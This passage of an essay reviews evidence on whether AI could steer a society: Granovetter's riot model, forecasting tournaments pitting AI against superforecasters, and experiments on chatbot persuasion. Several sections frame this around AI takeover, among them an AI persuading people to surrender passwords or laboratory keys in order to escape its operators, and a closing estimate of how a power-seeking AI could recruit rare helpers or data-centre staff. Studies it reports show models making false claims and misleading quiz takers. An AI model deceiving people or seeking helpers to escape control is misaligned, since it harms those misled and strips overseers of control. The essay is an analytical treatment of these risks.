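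### Why totals are easier to predict than people

Suppose each of a million people independently has a 5 percent chance of having a child this year. Nobody can say who will, but the total will almost certainly be close to 50,000. The typical deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 218 births, which is less than half a percent of the total. Unexpected births in some families offset unexpected childlessness in others. Life insurers rely on this to set prices without knowing which customers will die.

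Averages are also easier to predict than individual cases online. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier model of Twitter that explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades, but comparing its average predictions with average outcomes gave an R² of 0.98. If the model predicted ten reposts for each of a thousand links, the average would be close to ten, even though some links got none and others got a hundred. Similarly, Cantrell and colleagues found that measures combining several survey answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02.

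Errors cancel only if they are mostly independent. If the outcomes of any two of the million people had a correlation of only 0.01, because they all face the same economy, the typical deviation in the total would grow from 218 births to about 21,800, or 44 percent of the expected number. Adding more people would no longer reduce that percentage, because a recession affects all of them together. In the Netherlands, births rose from about 169,000 in 2020 to 179,000 in 2021, then fell to about 168,000 in 2022. If births were independent, chance would rarely change the total by more than about 1,200 from one year to the next, so most of these changes must have had common causes.

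A planner can often influence a total without knowing who will respond. A government that raises cigarette taxes can expect fewer people to smoke, though it can't predict which smokers will quit. This works best when people decide more or less separately. When they copy one another, as in Music Lab, a small difference at the start can change the total.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an extreme example in 1978. Imagine 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once enough others are rioting. One person needs no others, one needs one, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. Now suppose the person who needed one other rioter needs two instead. The first person riots alone and nobody joins. A survey would find almost the same average attitude in both crowds, so a forecaster would need to know exactly how many others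 each person required to predict which crowd would riot. An agitator would need much less information to cause a riot. After seeing it stall, the agitator could join in as the second rioter and set off everyone else.

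## Forecasting tournaments: do AI systems beat the best human forecasters?

A planner who wanted to steer a country would care more about elections, wars, prices and laws than about songs and school grades. Psychologists have scored people's forecasts of such events since the 1980s. AI systems now answer the same kinds of questions in public tournaments, so we can compare them directly with the best human forecasters.

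In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that AI can far surpass people in relatively few real-world mental tasks, such as chess, where speed matters a great deal. In many other tasks, they think, most of the remaining error is irreducible, so people are already close to the limit. Their two examples are forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interests.

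Comparing AI systems with the best human forecasters directly tests the objection from uncertainty. Most versions of the objection don't say how much uncertainty is irreducible, but Narayanan and Kapoor put the limit for geopolitical forecasting close to what the best people already achieve. If they are right, a superintelligence would forecast elections and wars about as well as a good team of people does now, and any advantage over a government would have to come from something other than better forecasts. If AI forecasts become much better than the best human ones, people were not near the limit.

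### How to score a forecast

Most forecasting research uses the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no forecast, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance that a government will fall, and it falls, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the same forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that a ceasefire will hold, and it collapses, the score is (0.3 − 0)², or 0.09. The average of the two is 0.065. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25.

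The Brier score also gives irreducible error an exact meaning. Let q be the chance of an event given everything anyone could have found out beforehand, and p the forecast. Over many such events,

average score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

If a candidate's chance of winning is 70 percent, the first term is 0.21, and no forecaster can reduce it. A forecaster who says 60 percent will score 0.22 on average, so knowing the exact chance would improve the score by only 0.01. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is already small for trained people.

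Nobody can observe q for a single election, so we can't split a forecaster's score into its two terms. But if another forecaster reliably scores better on the same questions, the first forecaster's second term can't have been zero.

### Superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected experts disagreed about how the Cold War was going, and began collecting forecasts that he could check. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than random guessing. Their forecasts were less accurate for more distant events, and those for five years ahead were close to chance.

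From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a much larger tournament, which Tetlock's team won by recruiting thousands of volunteers and identifying the best forecasters among them. The top 2 percent became known as superforecasters. They were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other volunteers about events 100 days away. Geopolitical forecasting could therefore be more accurate than the experts' poor results had suggested.

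But the tournament's questions were mostly about events within the next year, so it didn't show that anyone could predict much further ahead. Some slow developments may be predictable over longer periods. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5 to 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

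### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so an AI system can't have learned the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Some market questions require judgment about one-off events.

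The institute converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and constant guesses of 50 percent score 50:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, has several language models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. On market questions alone, it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

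The evidence for parity is a set of p-values, each the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the actual one if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Researchers usually call a gap real only if the p-value is below 0.05. Cassi's was 0.41, two xAI entries had 0.16 and 0.15, and Google DeepMind's had 0.14. So the data give no good reason to think the superforecasters are still ahead, but they don't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

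Harford later gave the index scores as 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. The top two scores both convert back to a Brier score of about 0.097. That is far from perfect, but we can't tell from the score how much better any forecaster could do.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters made a single round of forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems continually answer new questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's score. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on questions where the market scored 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's was −0.022 in August. This comparison assumes that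 beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as it is now, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. The institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was still gathering the human forecasts.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running live contests. It pays ten experienced forecasters, called Pros, to answer some of the same questions as the AI systems in its bot tournament, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus then combines the Pros' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer.

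The two teams' head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave 50 percent to what happened and the Pros gave 61 percent, the bots score about −20. If the Pros gave 50.6 percent, the bots score about −1.2. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for every season so far:

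| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer. With a p-value that high, the Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from luck. The bots seemed to fall further behind for a year, and then they almost caught up.

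The Pros still have some advantages that don't show in the averages. In spring they outscored the bots on 64 percent of the questions, according to Metaculus, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros also finished above every bot in spring, but by summer only four did. The bots were weakest on multiple-choice questions in spring and beat the Pros on numerical ones, though there were only 9 multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones.

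Adding bots to a team doesn't necessarily improve its score. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best. The weaker bots presumably shared many of the same mistakes, so those mistakes didn't cancel out.

People and bots compete individually in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, before the summer cup ended, a bot was in first place and bots held five of the top ten. De Neufville works with Preseen, but cautions that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests. One reason is that a forecaster can do well by answering more questions or updating more often, which is easy for bots.

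### Copied prices, easy questions and short horizons

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) is the sharpest criticism of the claim that AI systems match the best human forecasters. Good Judgment grew out of Tetlock's research and sells forecasts by human superforecasters. Its arguments are worth examining, even though it has a commercial reason to doubt that AI can replace those forecasters.

It objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials had shown that teams do better. This probably lowered the human score. However, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out, the benchmark compares one AI system with the median of several superforecasters, and a median is usually more accurate than a typical member of the group. The humans therefore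 still benefited from having their forecasts combined, even without the benefit of discussion. Cassi has a similar advantage, since it combines several models.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench shows entrants the recent price for each market question. When GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, was shown these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the model submitted the exact price for 26 of 122 questions.

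Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculates in *The Copier Line* that an entrant that submitted every market price it was shown as its forecast would have scored about 70.9 on the market questions in August. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 68.1 when they saw the prices and 51.5 when they didn't, and the second score is hardly better than that from always answering 50 percent. For most AI systems, then, a good score on market questions is weak evidence of their own judgment.

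But the top scores, 76.6 for Cassi and 75.6 for the superforecasters, were well above what a forecaster would score by copying the prices. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Among 527 forecasters, a few will look good by luck, and after allowing for the number of entries tested, Dominus could not show that either Cassi or the superforecasters reliably beat the price. When Dominus tested the two separately, because other people had already singled them out, both beat the price (p = 0.004 for Cassi and p = 0.017 for the superforecasters).

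The market questions are also easier than they sound. About half of them had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent. If an event has a 3 percent chance, a forecaster who says 3 percent gets an average Brier score of 0.029, while someone who already knew the outcome would score 0. Such small differences hardly distinguish a good forecaster from an excellent one, so these questions make parity more likely to appear. Good Judgment adds that some of the rest, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, mainly require looking up statistics.

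For harder questions, Good Judgment points to a *Financial Times* test of forecasts about American interest rates. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut came, but the Brier scores for forecasts of 100 percent and 92 percent differ by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to show that the confidence came from skill.

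In July, Good Judgment could also cite Metaculus, where the Pros had beaten the bots by a large margin. But in September, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) reported that the gap had nearly closed in the spring season. Several of the other objections don't apply to the Metaculus contests, since the Pros forecast live, their forecasts are hidden, and the questions include numerical and multiple-choice ones.

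These results don't answer the objection about short horizons. The spring questions concerned events between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but those resolved so far are mostly the shortest-range ones. Nobody has yet shown how well an AI system forecasts five years ahead. Nobody can do so quickly either, because any system old enough to have been tested over five years would be too old to be much of a guide to current ones.

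### A ceiling, or a line passing through it?

If the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what can be predicted, AI systems should improve until they match them and then level off. Otherwise, AI systems should go on to surpass them. Both views predict a tie at some point, so a tie alone would not show which is right.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander says he disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor in general but has not found a decisive refutation of their prediction. He extends the trend in Metaculus scores and expects AI systems to be well beyond the best human forecasters by summer 2027. He suggests that we should have a good idea of whether this is happening within a year, and a decisive answer within two.

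Between spring and summer, the two most recent Metaculus seasons, the bots' score rose by about one point, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The bots may have reached a ceiling, or noise may be hiding continued improvement. The earlier trend isn't much help either, since anyone who had extrapolated from the bots' scores from 2024 to mid-2025 would have expected them to stay far behind.

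A small lead would take a long time to confirm. In spring, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons of the same size. A large lead would be clear at once, as the Pros' 20-point lead was in mid-2025.

If the bots beat a live team of Pros by something like that margin in several seasons, on new questions that markets have not already come close to settling, the prediction would be wrong. It would gain support if several generations of AI models became much better at other tasks but still only matched the Pros. Results in between would be open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. The human team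 would also have to be limited to simple tools, because a Pro who can consult the best bot will never be far behind it, and that Pro's score would be a poor measure of what people can do.

We may be able to learn whether people have reached the limit before either side wins. The average of two teams' forecasts has a Brier score equal to the average of their two scores, minus a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. If one team says 60 percent and the other 80, a forecast of 70 improves on their average score by 0.01, whatever happens. Two equally accurate teams that regularly disagree therefore can't both be at the limit, because averaging their forecasts would do better than either. The Pros and bots evidently do disagree, since each side wins some questions by wide margins. So some of the error is reducible, although we would need the individual forecasts to calculate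 how much.

De Neufville notes that AI forecasters still can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes overconfident, and occasionally misapply the rules of probability. Fixing these faults should improve systems that already match skilled people. Their advantage is thoroughness, since they can do in half an hour research that would take de Neufville a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

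This thoroughness matters even if accuracy never improves. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI system took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether colds would become half as common by 2040, while a team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars. A planner with such a system could ask about thousands of events a day. One founder said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, largely by betting on more markets than a person could follow. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already made the easiest profits and competitors had similar systems.

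### What would happen if?

Forecasters in tournaments predict what will happen, but a planner choosing between two policies needs to know what would happen under each. A good tournament record doesn't guarantee good predictions about the effects of policies, as Lucas warned about economic models.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats conditional forecasting as one of the main open problems, now that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A better test is under way. The institute's researchers think that AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters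 at conditional questions, and they expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a recession is already on its way. The opposition will win the next election with a probability of 80 percent if the recession comes and 30 percent if it doesn't, and the winner has no effect on the economy. The four possible combinations are:

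| | Opposition wins | Opposition loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 32% | 8% |
| No recession | 18% | 42% |

If the opposition wins, the chance of a recession is 32/(32 + 18), or 64 percent. If it loses, the chance is 8/(8 + 42), or 16 percent. Both forecasts are correct, but a planner who kept the opposition out of office to prevent a recession would not make one less likely. To choose a policy, the planner needs a causal forecast, an estimate of how much the election result itself would change the chance of a recession.

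Alexander describes how an AI system might estimate the effect of an election result on a later outcome. The system could forecast the probability of every combination of the result, the outcome and other things that might influence both, such as an earlier war or the prior state of the economy. It could then compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method fails if the system leaves out an important common cause, and more computing power doesn't reveal which causes are missing.

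Causal forecasts are also hard to check, because an election happens only once. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute address this by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can save a game, change only one thing, and play it repeatedly to see the range of results, much as Music Lab ran the same song market eight times. They can use this method to test whether an AI system confuses conditional with causal questions, but not how well it understands real governments, which don't follow the rules of a game.

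### Distant and unprecedented events

On the question about colds, one AI system put the chance at 7 percent and another at 8.8 percent, while a human superforecaster said 5 to 10 percent. The forecasts are reassuringly consistent, but all three may be making the same mistake, and nobody will know before 2040.

The longest recent test with known answers covers about three years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That result is weak evidence about which group is right about the rest of the century.

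Superforecasters have been bad at predicting the progress of AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one that year, though a single miss could be bad luck, since one in twenty events with a 5 percent chance should happen. But Alexander says forecasters have erred in the same direction every year, which suggests a fault in the method. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, and this works poorly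 when something is changing faster than it ever has.

People who instead extended the trends in computing power and AI performance did better, at least on technical matters. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story of the next five years. Kokotajlo correctly expected text predictors to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to work as agents. Most of the political and cultural forecasts failed. AI propaganda did not surge as much as Kokotajlo feared, and the internet did not split into separate systems for rival ideologies. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, are also roughly on track. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors expected China to centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with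 one another.

Two scenarios with one main author are not much evidence, and people remember the 2021 story partly because its technical forecasts came true. Still, the pattern makes sense, because computing power and test scores have followed fairly smooth curves for years, while a government's decision to merge its laboratories may depend on a few officials and has no past trend to extrapolate. Nardo's examples of questions that now matter include whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, how the public will respond to accidents, and who most influences the president's views.

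Nardo also observes that the later scenario is less precise, although it covered a shorter period and a team spent months on it. It gives broad ranges of dates and two alternative endings, and the models behind it treat the political response as an outside input. A forecaster of AI progress can treat politics this way, but a planner trying to steer a country could not, because its success would depend on how officials and voters responded to what it did.

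## Political persuasion: how far AI can move people

A planner that can't foresee how voters and officials will respond might still talk them into doing what it wants. Social manipulation is one of Bostrom's six superpowers, and it would be especially useful to an AI with no army and little money. But in the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay as their prediction about forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

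The self-interest condition matters because people often give up nothing by agreeing, as when someone tells a researcher that they now favour a higher minimum wage. Someone asked to hand over a password, their savings or the keys to a laboratory has good reasons to refuse, and may have colleagues who will ask questions. An AI trying to escape its operators would need people to take risks like these, so Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will be much easier to control if the fear of superhuman persuasion proves unfounded. They complain that tests rarely involve a real sacrifice. In one, an AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

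### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a model that argued for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, they shifted opinions by 9.4 points on average across versions of the experiment. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants kept 36 to 42 percent of the original shift.

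The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased the effect:

| Change | Extra shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

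More computing makes models only slightly more persuasive. If the trend continued, adding 8 points would take 100,000 times more computing. Even this may be optimistic, because among models that companies had already trained with their own methods, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive.

Training for persuasion was another way to improve models, and it took fewer resources. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicted how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This raised the effect of a small model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model. The technique only requires predicting one step ahead, like the methods for controlling chaos.

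Personal data helped surprisingly little, given how much people worry about tailored messages. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The data in the British experiments covered little more than participants' initial opinions, their reasons and basic facts such as age and party. A chatbot that had talked with someone every day for a year would know far more. Still, a planner evidently doesn't need to understand people individually to change their answers.

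The number of factual claims mattered much more, accounting for 44 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between versions of the experiment. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with nearly 30 percent of the AI's claims inaccurate.

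The false claims were probably a side effect, not the reason the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to keep producing factual claims may run out of accurate ones.

People's choice between presidential candidates is harder to change than their opinions on policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the gain remained a month later. That is still more than political advertising usually achieves. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs,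 the shift reached double digits, presumably because fewer people had firm views on it.

### Debaters, canvassers and typing speed

None of these experiments compared AI with trained humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 6,923 people who didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. There were also canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

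| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. This coaching narrowed the AI's lead but didn't eliminate it.

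The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. It was then exactly as persuasive as they were, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Without those limits, the AI produced 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. They were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false.

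Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be wrong that people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least for changing opinions in written conversations, since some of the best debaters in the world fell well short of what was possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for tasks that depend on speed, and the debaters may have fallen short mainly because they typed slowly. A planner could use the advantage equally well whether it came from speed or from insight.

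*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found mixed results in comparisons with earlier models. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots no more persuasive than campaign videos in two experiments with 10,417 people. This may be partly because the researchers told the chatbots to build rapport and show vulnerability, as successful canvassers do. In the 2025 British experiments, a prompt based on that kind of canvassing did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive.

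### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war and the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

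The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still increased signatures. The researchers found no correlation between the two effects, but the first study compared only 15 versions, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures rose mostly among people who did. A planner that wants a crowd in the street may therefore do better to look for people who already agree with it than to convert its opponents. A few extra participants could matter a great deal, as in Granovetter's imagined riot.

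The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, so Hackenburg and colleagues also had the canvassers compete with an AI at raising money for the charity. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

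### Reach, fading and opposition

These experiments paid people to have the conversation. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when a campaign has to find its own audience, by advertising a chatbot on Facebook's parent company, Meta, and offering $1 to anyone who talked with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. In one of the survey experiments, a conversation had raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, of which 5 remained after five weeks. Suppose the advertisement reached 130 million American adults, about half of the total:

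| Stage | People | Share of those reached |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | 130,000,000 | 100% |
| Have a conversation | 1,150,000 | 0.88% |
| Net gain in supporters immediately | 149,000 | 0.11% |
| Net gain after five weeks | 57,000 | 0.044% |
| Net gain if a rival wins back half | 29,000 | 0.022% |

The last row is an assumption, and a rival with an equally good chatbot and the same budget might cancel the whole gain. The other rows depend on two generous assumptions: that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, and that everyone who changes their mind votes accordingly.

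A gain of 57,000 votes spread evenly over the country could have decided the 2000 presidential election, when the margin in Florida was 537 votes, but it would not have changed the result in 2020. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by a combined total of about 43,000 votes. Those states have about 7 percent of the population, so the campaign would have gained only about 4,000 votes there, or 8,000 with a chatbot twice as persuasive.

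Chen and colleagues estimate that a vote costs $48 to $74 through a chatbot and $100 through video advertising. But this comparison favours the chatbot, because it assumes that a chatbot would keep its full survey effect in the real world while an advertisement would keep only 1 percent. The median expert they consulted suggested 14 percent for advertisements, which would cut the cost of a vote through advertising to about $7.

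A company that already runs a popular chatbot would not have to buy an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment close to this situation, in which a chatbot tried for eight weeks to work universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into its conversations with users. After five weeks it had raised the subject with only a third of them. The researchers then changed the platform to encourage suitable conversations, but 40 percent of users still never encountered the subject. People talked more about jobs and the economy than about immigration or abortion, and a chatbot can't keep changing the subject without making the persuasion obvious. It could instead slant its answers when users raised a political subject, but it would have to wait for them to do so.

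Shifts in opinion also mostly fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Repeated conversations might maintain the effect. If each monthly conversation shifted someone by 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survived until the next one, the total would approach 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, after each conversation and fall to about 7 before the next. Repetition would therefore increase the effect only up to a limit, and the effect would fade once the conversations stopped.

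### Is the prediction already failing?

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion baseless. It cites *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which GPT-4 with access to personal information was more persuasive than human opponents in most debates. It also mentions suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly encouraged by a chatbot.

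The debates don't test the prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The other cases involve terrible harm and are a serious reason to worry about what chatbots do to vulnerable people. But they don't show that a chatbot was more persuasive than a trained human would have been, and it is hard to know what these people would have done without the chatbot.

The experiments come closer, but each lacks something that the prediction requires:

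| Experiment | What changed | Human rivals | Cost to the person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Opinions | None | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters and canvassers | Opinions | Experts | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, charity | Donations | Experts | Up to £1 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Signatures and donations | None | A few minutes, a few pence |
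| Quiz with paid persuaders | Answers | Ordinary people | Lost winnings |

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz in which participants earned money for correct answers while a partner tried to steer them towards the right or wrong one. Human partners earned money for succeeding. People working alone got 70 percent of the questions right. This fell to 62 percent when a human argued for the wrong answer, and to 55 percent when the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. So the AI was better than paid humans at getting people to act against their financial interest, although these humans had no particular training.

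However, the people it misled thought they were giving the right answer. Whether this counts depends on what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by people acting against their own interests. If they include people who are mistaken about what their interests are, as victims of fraud are, the quiz is early evidence against the prediction. If they mean only a knowing sacrifice, nobody has tested the prediction, and an ethical experiment would be hard to design.

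Claude's lead over human persuaders in the quiz also started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. After people saw through an attempt to mislead them, the share of Claude's suggestions they followed fell from 73 to 61 percent. An AI system would therefore find it harder to deceive the same people repeatedly than to deceive them once.

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that greater intelligence probably wouldn't let an AI take control by outmanoeuvring people. The persuasion experiments give their view some support. Extra computing made little difference, and the AI argued no better than a coached debater when it was held to human speed. But an AI outside the experiments wouldn't have to slow down for its opponents, and the systems tested were far from superintelligent. The results are evidence against the view that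 expert humans had already reached the limit of persuasion, but they don't show that a much more intelligent system would be much further ahead.

### A population or a few people

To control a population through persuasion, a planner would have to reach most people, repeat the message before its effect faded, get people to act on their new opinions, and prevail over everyone who argued the opposite. If all sides used the same few AI systems, the companies that run them might gain the most influence because they could decide which positions their models would argue for, but they would still need people to keep listening.

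An AI seeking power may need to persuade only a small number of people. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would do something dangerous for a persuasive stranger. An AI that asked a million people would find about 100 helpers, without having to predict who they were. But the other 999,900 or so would have refused, and only a few of them would need to raise the alarm. If the AI needed someone with access to a particular data centre, most of the helpers would also be useless. It would then have to persuade one of a few dozen employees, who know each other and may have been trained to recognise such an approach.

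## An AI chief executive: does intelligence help with long-term strategy?

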